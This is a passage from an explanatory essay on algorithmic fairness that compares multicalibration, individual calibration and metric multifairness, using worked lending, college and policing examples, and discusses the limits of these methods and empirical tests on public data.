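In this sense, 0.8 is a defensible score for all 25 applicants. The lender can tell a strong applicant that no test in the class could have shown her score to be wrong. She can reply that the lender chose which tests to include in the class. Her complaint is then about how thoroughly the lender looked for differences among applicants. The mayor of the rainy city had the same kind of complaint when he or she suspected that wind records could have improved the forecast.

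People often say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" in every group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that this is a mistake, because each person belongs to many groups. For example, the original score of 0.5 was right for the 100 applicants as a whole, but stood for an 80% chance among the 25 with steady jobs and a 40% chance among the rest. Multicalibration answers the objection for every group in C, but among the 25, a score of 0.8 still stands for a 90% chance in 20 cases and a 40% chance in 5.

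The upper two levels are harder to satisfy. At the lower two, a predictor can always pass every test without being much more complicated than the tests themselves. Dwork, Kim and colleagues prove that, under plausible assumptions about computation, this is not always possible at the upper two. A fairly simple program may therefore pass every test based on its past predictions but fail once the board can ask it about other patients. The researchers see this as a scientific reason to let auditors query the risk tools that courts use, not just see a list of past scores.

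### Starting from the individual

A single formula covers the whole range from calibration on the population to calibration for one person. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives a version of it, which for yes-or-no outcomes is

Pr(outcome | score, A) = score,

where A is whatever else the auditor takes into account. If A is empty, the formula describes ordinary calibration. If A is race, it describes calibration within racial groups, and if A is the person's whole file, it describes individual calibration. At this last extreme, as with single-person groups, only p* passes, a point that *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) also makes.

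Multicalibration starts with groups and moves towards that extreme by adding smaller ones. Höltgen and Williamson think this order is wrong because calibration is first of all a property of a single point, meaning a particular set of features. With unlimited data, an auditor would compare the applicant's score with the repayment rate among people with exactly the same features. She groups the applicant with people whose features differ only because she has too few exact matches.

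If groups are only a substitute for missing data, an auditor should choose the ones that best stand in for the applicant. Höltgen and Williamson suggest using the applicant's nearest neighbours, the k people in the records whose features are most similar to the applicant's. The auditor averages the errors for these neighbours to estimate the error for the applicant. Each applicant has their own group, and these groups overlap.

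The neighbours should be close in their features, not just in their scores. The usual test of calibration puts everyone with a similar score together, which can mix a small minority with a much larger group. If the scores are too high for the minority and slightly too low for the others, the errors can cancel. Adding the minority to C solves this, but only if someone thinks to do it. The auditor could find the same error by looking at each applicant's neighbours, without naming any group.

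She still has to choose k. Höltgen and Williamson show that the errors in two groups can cancel out when she merges them, which favours small groups. But the variance of the estimated error is inversely proportional to group size, which favours large ones. They also prove that as the number of records grows without limit, the estimates converge on the true errors for individuals, provided that k also grows but its share of the records shrinks to zero. The result assumes that true probabilities exist, which they consider questionable.

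In practice, an applicant may have no near neighbours. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 records and looks for people within a range that covers a tenth of each feature's scale. If people are spread evenly, she can expect 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 neighbours with two features, but only 10,000 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.000001 with ten. She must then either widen the range until it includes people who are not much like the applicant, or decide which features matter. In the example of the 25, the neighbours would reveal the 5 weak applicants only if the auditor's measure of distance reflected the pattern in their bank records.

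This approach therefore needs a similarity metric too, although Höltgen and Williamson note that its exact form matters less than it does for the Lipschitz condition. The auditor uses the metric only to choose whose outcomes to check a score against, not to limit how far apart two people's scores may be. If the metric is slightly wrong, she is still estimating the error in the applicant's score, but slightly less accurately.

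Höltgen and Williamson also separate accuracy from fairness. They propose measuring fairness by how unequal the errors are across groups, so the measure is zero whenever every group has the same error. Scores that are equally far off for every group therefore count as fair, as they do under Eva's base rate tracking, but they violate multicalibration once the error exceeds the tolerance.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) shows that a forecaster that is calibrated for individuals, in a sense that relies on randomised forecasts, is also calibrated on any sufficiently large group. The developer does not need to list the groups, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which ones will need protection, or when privacy rules hide who belongs to them. However, the developer can be confident of achieving individual calibration only on the training data.

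### Similar people and similar probabilities

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that in many applications it is natural to measure the distance between two people by |p*(x) − p*(y)|, the difference in their chances of the outcome. Under that metric, multicalibration limits how differently a lender can treat similar groups. If two groups in C each have an average score within α of their average p*, the gap between their average scores can exceed the gap between their average p* by at most 2α. For example, if both groups repay 60% of the time and α is 0.05, their average scores can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

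The limit applies to the averages of groups in C, not to pairs of people. The 5 weak applicants with steady jobs and the 75 others each have a 40% chance of repaying. They are at distance 0 under this metric, so the Lipschitz condition requires the same score for all of them, but the multicalibrated scores are 0.8 for the 5 and 0.4 for the 75. Adding the 5 to C as a group would close this gap, but it would not help the next few people whom C fails to separate.

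For any other metric, multicalibration can require gaps in scores that individual fairness forbids. Suppose the college that disregards night work has many students with a 70% chance of finishing and many with a 60% chance because they work nights, and that C contains both groups. If the average score in each group must be within 2 points of the group's average chance, the two average scores must be at least 6 points apart. The college can't satisfy both this requirement and its own metric.

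The college could remove both groups from C. If the two are equally large and nothing else in C separates them, it could give all these students a score of 0.65, and the scores would still be multicalibrated. But scores of 0.7 and 0.6 would also be multicalibrated, so a smaller class allows equal treatment without requiring it. Enlarging C brings the scores closer to p*, and so further from what the college considers fair. To enforce its own view of similarity, the college needs a condition that directly compares the scores of similar students.

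## Treating similar groups similarly: guarantees over sets of pairs

The college that disregards night work can compare its students' scores directly by using metric multifairness, which Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) proposed in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*. Like multicalibration, metric multifairness must hold throughout a large class C, but here C contains sets of pairs of people. The condition compares the gap between two people's scores with the distance between them, whereas multicalibration compares scores with outcomes.

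### From sets of pairs to single pairs

Kim and colleagues use scores from −1 (a certain no) to 1 (a certain yes), so distances run from 0 to 2. A predictor f is metric multifair if, for every set of pairs S in C,

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance.

For the college, let S contain every pair made up of one student who works nights and one who doesn't. The college regards the two students in each pair as alike, so every distance is 0. Their chances of finishing, 60% and 70%, become 0.2 and 0.4 on the new scale, so accurate scores would differ by 0.2. If τ is 0.05, the college must reduce the average gap to 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points.

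The formula averages the absolute value of each gap, so favouring the first student in half the pairs and the second in the rest does not make the gaps cancel. However, a small gap in one pair can offset a large gap in another. For example, two pairs at distance 0.1 with gaps of 0 and 0.2 satisfy the condition even if τ is zero.

Now suppose C contains each pair as a separate set. Each average then covers only one pair, so the condition becomes |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + τ for every pair, which is the Lipschitz condition up to the tolerance τ. Splitting sets of pairs therefore ends at individual fairness, whereas splitting groups of people led to a lottery under parity and to p* under calibration. The difference is that the formula for pairs included the similarity metric d from the start, and someone outside the process had to supply it.

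*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) also derives both individual and group fairness from one general condition, which yields one or the other depending on which changes to the population it covers. The individual version again takes a metric as given.

Enforcing the condition on every pair would require knowing every distance. Kim and colleagues want to use only a small sample of distances, so they require each set in C to contain at least a fraction γ of the pairs from which the sample is drawn. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) therefore describes their condition as a statistical notion of fairness, an average version of the 2012 definition.

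### Why traditional groups protect weakly

A regulator might build C from familiar groups, with one set containing all pairs of a black and a white applicant, another containing all pairs of a man and a woman, and so on. Kim and colleagues warn that this protects people very weakly.

Suppose a lender scores two groups of 100 applicants each. Group 1 has 80 strong applicants and 20 weak ones, and group 2 has 20 strong and 80 weak. The distance between two applicants is 0 if they have the same strength and 1 otherwise. The lender ignores strength and gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.34 and everyone in group 2 a score of −0.34.

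| Applicant from group 1 | Applicant from group 2 | Share of pairs | Distance | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 16% | 0 | 0.68 |
| Strong | Weak | 64% | 1 | 0.68 |
| Weak | Strong | 4% | 1 | 0.68 |
| Weak | Weak | 16% | 0 | 0.68 |

The average distance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which equals the average gap, so the lender passes even with a tolerance of zero. Yet it scored the 20 weak applicants in group 1 above the 20 strong ones in group 2.

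If C also contains the set of pairs in the first row, the lender fails, because the average distance in that set is 0. Adding the set in the last row as well would force the lender to give all strong applicants the same score and all weak applicants the same score, if τ is zero. (As under the Lipschitz condition, it could still score the weak ones higher.)

The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which sets contain similar people. For example, she can put into C every set that a short decision tree can pick out, then use the sampled distances to find the sets with a small average distance. But if no set in C separates strong applicants from weak ones, the lender in the table still passes.

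### What a set promises its pairs

Kim and colleagues prove that when the two people in each pair in a set S are similar on average, individual fairness approximately holds for most of those pairs. If the average distance in S is at most ε, then for any p between 0 and 1, the gap in score exceeds the distance by at most (ε + τ)/p for at least a share 1 − p of the pairs.

Suppose the average distance is 0.02, the tolerance is 0.03 and p is 0.25. For at least 75% of the pairs, the gap exceeds the distance by at most

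(0.02 + 0.03)/0.25 = 0.2

on the scale from −1 to 1, or ten percentage points. The reason is that metric multifairness limits the average gap to 0.05. If more than a quarter of the pairs had gaps above 0.2, those pairs alone would push the average above 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

The same set supports other promises, which become looser as they cover more pairs.

| Share of pairs covered | Largest excess of gap over distance |
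|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.5 |
| 97.5% | 2 (no real limit) |

The remaining quarter of the pairs have no individual limit. Their gaps count only towards the set's average, so one pair in 40 could have the largest possible gap of 2 if all the others had no gap.

These pairs can all involve the same few people. Suppose S pairs each of 100 strong applicants in one group with each of 100 strong applicants in another, giving 10,000 pairs. The lender gives two members of the first group a score of −1 and everyone else a score of 1. Those two appear in 200 pairs, each with a gap of 2, so the average gap is 0.04. This is within the limit of 0.05, although the lender is certain to refuse two people and accept 198 others who are, on average, almost exactly like them. Another set in C might expose this, but only if the two applicants appear in a larger share of its pairs.

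Kim and colleagues argue that if C is rich enough, the guarantees for many overlapping sets together provide individual fairness for a significant fraction of the population. That depends on C containing sets with small average distances. If the average distance in a set is 0.5, the formula with p = 0.25 allows an excess of 2.12, which is more than the largest possible gap.

### Enforcing a metric without learning it

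The algorithm starts from a random sample of pairs with a distance for each, which a regulator might collect from a panel of experts. The answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. If the true distance is 0.2, for example, one expert in ten could say 2 and the rest 0. The algorithm would enforce any bias that the experts share.

From this sample, the algorithm estimates the average distance in every set in C. It then adjusts a linear model, which scores people by a weighted sum of their features, in many small steps:

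1. It looks for a set whose average gap exceeds its average distance by more than four-fifths of τ.
2. If it finds one, it changes the weights so as to bring the scores in that set's pairs closer together.
3. If it finds none, it saves the current weights and then changes them to reduce the model's loss, meaning its prediction error.

The algorithm ends by averaging all the saved weights. Averaging cannot create a new violation, because the gap between two people's average scores is never larger than the average gap between their scores. The unused fifth of τ leaves room for errors in the estimates. The result is a single model that gives identical files identical scores, unlike the random mixture of classifiers that Kearns and colleagues' game produces.

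Suppose strong applicants score 0.6 in one group and 0 in another of equal size. The average distance between them is 0.1, and τ is 0.1. The gap exceeds the distance by 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.08, so the algorithm moves the scores together until the gap is 0.18. The next steps reduce the loss and pull the scores apart again, so the algorithm makes another repair. If the loss is the squared difference from the original scores, the final scores will be close to 0.39 and 0.21.

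The repair step uses only the pairs in the set and their current scores. The metric affects only whether a set needs repair, and only through the set's average distance. Suppose S contains two pairs. One metric puts them at distances 0.1 and 0.3, and another at 0.3 and 0.1. Both have an average of 0.2, so if they also agree on the averages of all the other sets in C, the algorithm runs the same way with either metric.

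The algorithm therefore never learns the metric, and the metric doesn't have to follow any simple rule. The regulator's metric can depend on facts that the lender isn't allowed to see, such as race. But if the algorithm can't determine which of two pairs is at distance 0.1, it can't guarantee that pair the smaller gap.

The number of sampled distances needed is of the order of

log(|C|/δ) / (γτ²),

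where δ is the accepted chance of failure. Suppose there are twenty yes/no attributes, and each set in C can require, forbid or ignore each attribute for each of the two people. That allows 3⁴⁰ sets, or about 12 quintillion. If γ and τ are 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives about 47,000 distances, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. This number does not grow with the population, whereas 10,000 applicants already form about 50 million pairs.

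γ must be smaller than the sizes of the groups suggest. If two groups each make up a tenth of the population, and the panel sees random pairs, only 1% of the pairs have their first member in one group and their second in the other. To cover that set, γ must be 0.01, and the panel must judge ten times as many pairs as it would if γ were 0.1. Kim and colleagues point out that a regulator can choose which pairs to sample, so she could show the panel more pairs from small groups.

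A small sample of distances, however, is not enough to guarantee fairness for every large set of pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs on the order of log|C| random distances, or its predictions may be almost as poor as if it had none. Computing time is also a limit, because each step requires a search for a violated set, although the number of steps does not depend on the number of sets in C. As with subgroup fairness and multicalibration, the search is fast if C has a fast agnostic learner, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method works for every C.

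The lender can also use the algorithm to correct finished scores for a fixed list of people, without access to the data behind the scores. The guarantee then covers only the people on the list. Kim and colleagues suggest this approach for advertising, where advertisers could state their preferred policy and the platform could then adjust it.

The algorithm works with any metric, so a regulator can choose one that combines accuracy with correction for past disadvantage. Kim and colleagues propose mixing credit scores with a metric that treats the top percentiles of each group as similar. If two applicants are each in the top tenth of their own group but 0.6 apart on credit scores, an equal mixture would put them 0.3 apart. Putting more weight on credit scores would let the lender treat them more differently.

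### A known metric with a few unfair pairs

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, assume instead that the lender knows the whole metric. Their condition, approximate metric-fairness, uses scores from 0 to 1 and requires that for two people drawn at random,

Pr[|f(x) − f(x′)| > d(x, x′) + s] ≤ α,

where s is a small allowance. A share α of random pairs may break the Lipschitz condition by more than s, and the definition places no limit on how badly.

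Even a lender with a perfect metric has a reason to want this exception, because it trains its model on a sample of people but has to treat new applicants fairly too. If the sample contains nobody from some very small group, a model can be fair to every pair in the sample and still discriminate against that group. But Rothblum and Yona prove that approximate metric-fairness carries over from a large enough sample to the population, provided the model is not too flexible.

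They also show that requiring fairness for every pair can make learning infeasible. In their example, a very simple rule predicts everyone's outcome perfectly. Under one metric, all people are at distance 1, so the rule is fair. Under another, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 who has the opposite outcome. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can tell the two metrics apart, even when given their full descriptions. An efficient learner that must be fair to every pair therefore has to allow for hidden counterparts, and can do little better than guess.

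Approximate metric-fairness permits the accurate rule under both metrics, because a random pair almost never consists of a person and their counterpart. But under the second metric, a person's counterpart is the one person exactly like them, and the rule treats the two in opposite ways.

The violations that α allows can also all involve the same few individuals. In a population of 1,000 with α at 0.01, a lender could treat five people unfairly compared with everyone else and still meet the condition, because just under 1% of random pairs include any of the five. Rothblum and Yona say that their condition does not protect individuals or small groups.

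The guarantee does limit how many people can be treated unfairly in comparison with many others. If α₁ × α₂ is at least α, at most a share α₁ of people can be treated unfairly in comparison with more than a share α₂ of the population. With α at 0.01, for example, at most 10% of people can be treated unfairly in comparison with more than 10% of the population, and at most 2% in comparison with more than half.

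This guarantee can fail to protect a subgroup larger than α when its members have few close peers, although Gohar and Cheng summarise it as protecting every such subgroup. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and each member is similar to only 5% of the population, all of them outside the minority. A lender could treat every member unfairly compared with all of these peers. The unfair pairs would make up 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 of all random pairs, which α = 0.01 allows. Each member's other pairs count as fair because the people in them are dissimilar.

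Kim and colleagues describe approximate metric-fairness as stricter than their own condition because it is meant to protect all large enough groups, not only those in a chosen class. For example, if a set contains 20% of all pairs, α is 0.01 and s is 0.05, then at most 0.01/0.2 = 5% of the set's pairs can break the limit. Even if each of those exceeds its distance by 1, the most possible on this scale, the average excess over the set is at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10. So the set satisfies the formula for metric multifairness with a tolerance of about 0.10, even if nobody identified it beforehand. A set containing only 1% of pairs has no such protection, but a regulator using metric multifairness could add it to C and sample enough distances to cover it.

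### Few tests and few direct successors

Kim and colleagues called their results theoretical and left experiments to future research. Tests of metric multifairness on real decisions appear to be rare, as do papers from 2025 and 2026 that directly extend it. There is therefore little evidence about how often a practical class C would contain sets of similar people, which determines how much protection individual pairs receive.

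In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead try to learn the metric, using only relative questions like Ilvento's (is A more like B or C?) and allowing for mistaken answers. In their model, an expert picks the closer person about 88% of the time when the two options are at squared distances of 1 and 3 from A, but only about 55% of the time when the squared distances are 1 and 1.2. The learned metric approaches the true one as the number of people grows, and in experiments, a model that was fair under the learned metric was similarly fair under the true one.

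This would allow a lender to compare any two people, but it assumes that the true metric is a weighted distance between people's features. Metric multifairness does not require this assumption. Olson and colleagues argue that guarantees for groups, including large classes of overlapping groups, would be unsatisfactory in personalised medicine, where a patient needs a reliable individual prediction.

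Other methods still compare individual pairs, but fewer of them. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes several that enforce the Lipschitz condition only among close neighbours. Shah limits the score difference for every pair on a specified list and gives a formula for the smallest change in scores that satisfies all the limits. For example, if two people's scores differ by 0.4 and the limit is 0.1, each score moves 0.15 toward the other.

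In *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, Ding, Song and colleagues (2026) audit models on sampled pairs. They measure the share of pairs whose gap exceeds a tolerance, much as Rothblum and Yona do, and also the average excess. Their pairs compare predictions from different tasks, such as a patient's risk of death and length of stay, so they do not test metric multifairness. But they identify a problem that could affect any such audit when the tolerance comes from distances inside the model being tested. If stretching those distances raises the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2, a gap of 0.15 no longer counts as a violation, even though no prediction has changed. They found that tolerances set this way varied substantially between models, and they recommend fixing one tolerance in advance for all models.

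## What multigroup guarantees leave unprotected

A multigroup guarantee covers only the groups in the class C, whether they are groups of people or of pairs of people. A regulator who asks for multicalibration instead of individual fairness no longer has to set distances between people, but somebody still has to choose C.

### Choosing the groups

The regulator could build C from the traits that discrimination law protects, from simple rules over whatever the lender records, or from knowledge of how a society treats people.

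| Source of the groups | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Protected traits | Black women over 40 | The strong minority applicants in the rigged interviews |
| Simple rules over the lender's data | Renters with two jobs | Groups that are missing from the data |
| Social knowledge | Speakers of a stigmatised dialect | Groups that nobody has thought of |

The law defines protected traits, but Binns notes that some groups may need protection before the law defines them. Rules over the data can pick out such groups without anyone naming them, although many of the groups will mean nothing to the public. Social knowledge can correct a badly chosen category. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, give the example of Gender Shades, which studied face-analysis software and sorted people by skin type rather than race because racial labels change over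 time and from place to place.

In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong doubts that any way of choosing groups can work as long as fairness means equal rates between them. The regulator faces a dilemma. If she requires parity for every combination of attributes, she has to keep splitting groups. *Unfairness in AI* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, illustrates this with black women who are working-class, queer, disabled and so on, until only the individual is left. If the regulator stops earlier, her selection of groups is arbitrary, and unfairness can go undetected in the groups she left out. Gohar and Cheng apply the second half of the dilemma to methods that limit C to groups an algorithm can search efficiently. They think these methods risk repeating the gerrymandering that the methods were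 meant to prevent, and want the people affected to have more say in the design.

The splitting ends at single-person groups, so it isn't the infinite regress Kong calls it. Under statistical parity, the standard she mainly discusses, the result is a lottery with equal odds for everyone, so she is right that a regulator can't just keep splitting. Her case against stopping earlier is weaker. A regulator has a good reason to stop before groups of three people, because nobody can reliably measure a rate among three people. The regulator also doesn't have to pick one level of detail, since C can include black applicants, black women and black women over 40 all at once. But while sample size explains why a regulator can't check a tiny group, it doesn't explain why the group's members deserve less protection, or settle whether to include disability among the attributes.

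Kong also objects that crossing attributes draws attention to identities rather than to the oppression that makes them matter. Gender Shades found that commercial programs misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women's faces, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men's. Kong suggests that the training photographs showed mostly white people and men, and that the teams building the software included few people likely to notice this. A company could equalise its error rates without changing how it collects photographs or whom it hires. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) takes up her complaint that researchers often mistake fairness between subgroups for the whole of intersectionality.

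That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats equal rates as the goal, but not of using the groups to find problems. The researchers found this one by crossing skin type with gender. Kong does not want to abandon categories. Her argument suggests that a regulator should choose which combinations of categories to examine by asking people who know how discrimination works in a particular market.

Choosing the groups still leaves open who carries the burden of proof. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out that intersectional groups tend to be small, and that checking fairness for them raises both moral and statistical questions about method. They sketch a solution based on simple hypothesis tests.

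Suppose a lender gives a group of 20 people a score of 0.5, when their true chance of repaying is 0.7. If an auditor presumes that the scores are right and tests them at the usual 5% level, she will need at least 15 repayments to conclude that they are too low. She will see that many only about 42% of the time, so the lender will usually pass. If she instead presumes that the scores are wrong and asks the lender to show that they are within 10 percentage points of the truth, the lender can't pass even with perfect scores, because the margin of error for 20 people is about 22 points. With small groups, the result depends largely on which presumption the auditor adopts, and she can't use statistics to choose between them.

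### Whether a list of groups is easier to agree on than a metric

Disagreements about C are easier to resolve than disagreements about a metric. If two regulators disagree about which groups matter and the requirement is accuracy, they can put both lists into C. The lists never conflict, because the benchmark probabilities p* are accurate on every group, and the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If the regulators disagree about a metric, they can satisfy both versions by taking the smaller distance for each pair of people, but this can require giving everyone the same score.

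The regulators can easily agree on C because a list of groups doesn't settle which differences between people may affect their treatment, the question that made the metric contentious. The list only determines where scores must match outcomes. Adding a group can also do harm. If a college adds students who work nights to C, it has to give them lower scores, which some people think is unfair.

Even listing groups is hard in practice. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta applied multicalibration to its models. Many of its engineers struggled to define the relevant groups and had no guidelines to follow. The researchers therefore built a method, MCGrad, that needs only a list of features from an engineer, such as age and country. It fits decision trees to these features and the model's current score to find sets of people whose scores are too high or too low. It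 then corrects the scores and repeats the search until predictions on held-out data stop improving.

This means that the groups are chosen indirectly, through the features and the program's settings. By default, each of MCGrad's trees has at most five leaves, so at most four conditions lead to any leaf. Tax and colleagues chose the defaults by testing many settings on 35 of the company's datasets. They kept only settings that never made predictions worse, then picked the one with the lowest average multicalibration error. That is a sensible way to configure software, but it means that a search for good predictions helped determine which groups count.

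### Small groups and people without a group

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested multicalibration only on groups that made up more than 0.5% of a dataset. They call this a "sweet spot". With smaller groups, the algorithms tend to fit noise in the training data, and with only large groups, the guarantee may be little better than ordinary calibration.

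In a country of 300 million people, a group just below that threshold could have almost 1.5 million members. In one of the study's smaller datasets, with 11,000 people, the threshold is 55 people, and a rate measured among 55 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A percentage threshold is therefore too strict for large populations and too lenient for small samples. A regulator with national data could reasonably set the threshold as a number of people instead.

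MCGrad requires a minimum number of training records at each end point of a tree, and that minimum depends on how common the outcome is. Each end point must contain at least 160 records, and the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over those records, where f(x) is a record's score, must be at least 20. With scores near 0.5, each record adds 0.25, so 160 records are more than enough. With scores near 0.01, each adds only 0.0099, so an end point needs about 2,020 records. The rule keeps MCGrad from treating an event as impossible for some set of people just because none of them happened to experience it. But it also gives less protection to a small group when the outcome is rare, such as fraud or serious illness.

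Some of these limits come from a shortage of data rather than from the method. A regulator can require lenders to pool their records or keep them for longer, and then add smaller groups to C. This works for a group of 500 people, but no practical amount of pooling will produce enough people like the members of a group of five.

A multigroup guarantee also doesn't help people whom no rule in C picks out, such as the 20 strong applicants who differed from 5 weaker ones only by a complicated pattern in their bank records. If somebody proposed that pattern as a new group, the auditor could test it on next year's applicants. But the 20 can't propose it, because none of them can see the others' records. The lender can see all the records, but has little reason to look for the pattern if it already has enough good borrowers.

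### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Multicalibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, so any systematic error in the records becomes an error in the scores. Kong traces the racial gap in COMPAS scores to disparities elsewhere in American society, such as the disproportionate policing and mass incarceration of black people.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom go on to commit another crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 80% of those who reoffend, compared with 40% in the second.

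| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom police arrest | 240 | 120 |
| Average score that multicalibration requires | 0.24 | 0.12 |

If C contains the two neighbourhoods as separate groups, the average score in the first must be about twice that in the second, even though their residents behave the same way. If C contained them only as a single combined group, the tool could satisfy the guarantee by giving everyone a score of 0.18. Splitting the population therefore makes the scores follow the bias in policing more closely.

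Hansen et al. and Tax et al. both test on a set of American mortgage records, and Tax et al. describe the outcome to predict as whether the application was accepted. A model that is accurate on every group in these data therefore predicts what lenders decided. If the lenders discriminated against black women, the model has to give them lower scores to be accurate for that group.

A lender's own repayment records have a different gap, because they exclude everyone it refused. If a lender approved women only when they looked exceptionally safe, its records would show repayment rates only for those women. Scores based on those records could be accurate for every group of past borrowers and still be badly wrong for the women it turned away.

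Eva answered this kind of objection by saying that a lender can correct for injustice when it makes decisions. That is reasonable if someone actually makes the correction. But a court that receives scores of 0.24 and 0.12, and is told they are accurate for every group, has no obvious reason to adjust them.

Another reply is to choose a better outcome or correct the recorded one, since multicalibration works with any measurable outcome. If the police in the first neighbourhood arrest 80% of reoffenders, the true rate there is 0.24/0.8 = 0.30. If researchers know only that this share is between 60% and 90%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 40%. The correction needs evidence from outside the arrest records, such as a survey of victims, and an auditor can't obtain that evidence by adding groups to C.

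A metric learned from arrests would have the same problem. But a regulator who sets the metric by hand could treat defendants from the two neighbourhoods as alike if their histories match, and metric multifairness would then limit the gap between their scores. She would need to be confident that the difference in arrests comes from policing, but wouldn't need to know the true rate of reoffending.

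### When nobody recorded the trait

An auditor can't check scores for black women if the lender never recorded race or gender. Wang and colleagues point out that European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. In the United States, they note, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires creditors to ensure fairness without collecting or using information on an applicant's race, religion or sex. Mortgages are a partial exception, since the mortgage records in these tests include race, ethnicity and gender. People also withhold this information, for example when they apply for jobs in a field dominated by the other gender and fear discrimination.

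The usual substitute is a proxy, a group that the auditor infers from other data such as addresses or patterns of behaviour. Wang and colleagues warn that a poor proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender scores every black applicant 10 points too low and everyone else accurately. If the auditor's proxy is a district where 60% of applicants are black, she will measure an error of only 6 points. Now suppose the lender instead scores everyone in that district 10 points too low and everyone else accurately. If half of all black applicants live there, their average error is 5 points, but the auditor will measure 10.

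A proxy can still support a guarantee if the auditor knows how often it is wrong. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants are black. The proxy also labels 2,000 people as black, but it wrongly includes 200 people and misses 200 black applicants. If the lender's scores are accurate on average for the proxy group, the errors for black applicants add up to at most 400, because the two groups differ by 400 people and no score can be off by more than 1. The average error for black applicants is therefore at most 400/2,000 = 0.2.

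In general, let π be the true group's share of the population, q the proxy group's share, e the average error on the proxy group, and m the share of people whom the proxy puts on the wrong side. Then

|average error on the true group| ≤ (q|e| + m)/π.

This limit is the worst case for errors among the people the proxy misclassifies, so the real error will often be much smaller. But in the example, a lender whose proxy is right for 96% of applicants can certify only that black applicants' scores are within 20 points of the truth on average. The lender can lower the limit by reducing e, but not below m/π without a better proxy.

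When an auditor has to infer attributes from proxies, the limit on the audit's error is looser for finer groups. If a proxy for race is wrong for 4% of applicants and a proxy for gender for 3%, the two together could misplace up to 7% of applicants when the auditor looks for black women. If black women make up 10% of applicants, the limit rises to 0.07/0.1, or 70 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Each added proxy brings more errors and shrinks the group they are measured against, which makes it harder to find the disparities within broad groups that crossing attributes was supposed to reveal.

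The auditor also can't calculate m from the lender's files. She needs a sample of people for whom she has both the proxy and the true trait, perhaps from a survey, and she has to assume that the proxy works about as well for the lender's applicants. So someone has to collect some sensitive data, though the lender doesn't need to hold it.

Some methods use no groups and instead improve results for the people on whom the model performs worst. Wang and colleagues note that these may be people the model happened to misclassify, rather than members of a disadvantaged community. They also describe individual fairness as well suited to missing data because it does not require group labels. The Lipschitz condition itself does not require them, but the metric may still depend on race, as it did for the university that wanted to correct for a biased admissions test.

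### Tests on public data

Until 2024, nobody had systematically tested how much multicalibration algorithms improve ordinary models. Hansen and colleagues ran them more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. Five datasets were tables of facts about people, such as income or credit history, and four contained images or text. The researchers compared uncorrected models with models corrected by multicalibration or by older methods that ignore groups. One older method, isotonic regression, adjusts scores to match outcomes across the whole population without reversing the order of any two people.

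The next table shows the calibration error in the worst group for models trained on a survey of medical care. An error of 0.1 means that scores in that group are off by about 10 points.

| Type of model | No correction | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
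| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The algorithm helped the two models that were already badly calibrated but did nothing for the other two. Across the tables of personal data, Hansen and colleagues found that models with good overall calibration tended to be well calibrated on the groups too. The mortgage records were an exception. On those, multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07, although it also reduced a neural network's accuracy by about 2%. The researchers repeated the experiments with a second set of groups and reached mostly the same conclusions, so the results do not seem to depend on one choice of C.

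The algorithm has the same error and the same 83.5% accuracy in every row, probably because its best version used all of the data for corrections and left none for training the original model. In Tax and colleagues' version of these data, 16.9% of people have the outcome, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right 83.1% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. The corrected scores were therefore reasonably accurate for groups but did little to distinguish one person from another, much like the lender that gave a whole community its average score.

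The results were better for images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The largest reduction was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a model classifying tissue images. On the online comments, isotonic regression did better than the original algorithm, with an error of 0.032 against 0.043. However, the tissue images, online comments and product reviews in these tests do not correspond to individual people, and some groups consisted of reviews containing a word such as "book". The experiments show that the algorithm can work with plenty of data, but they provide little evidence about fairness to people.

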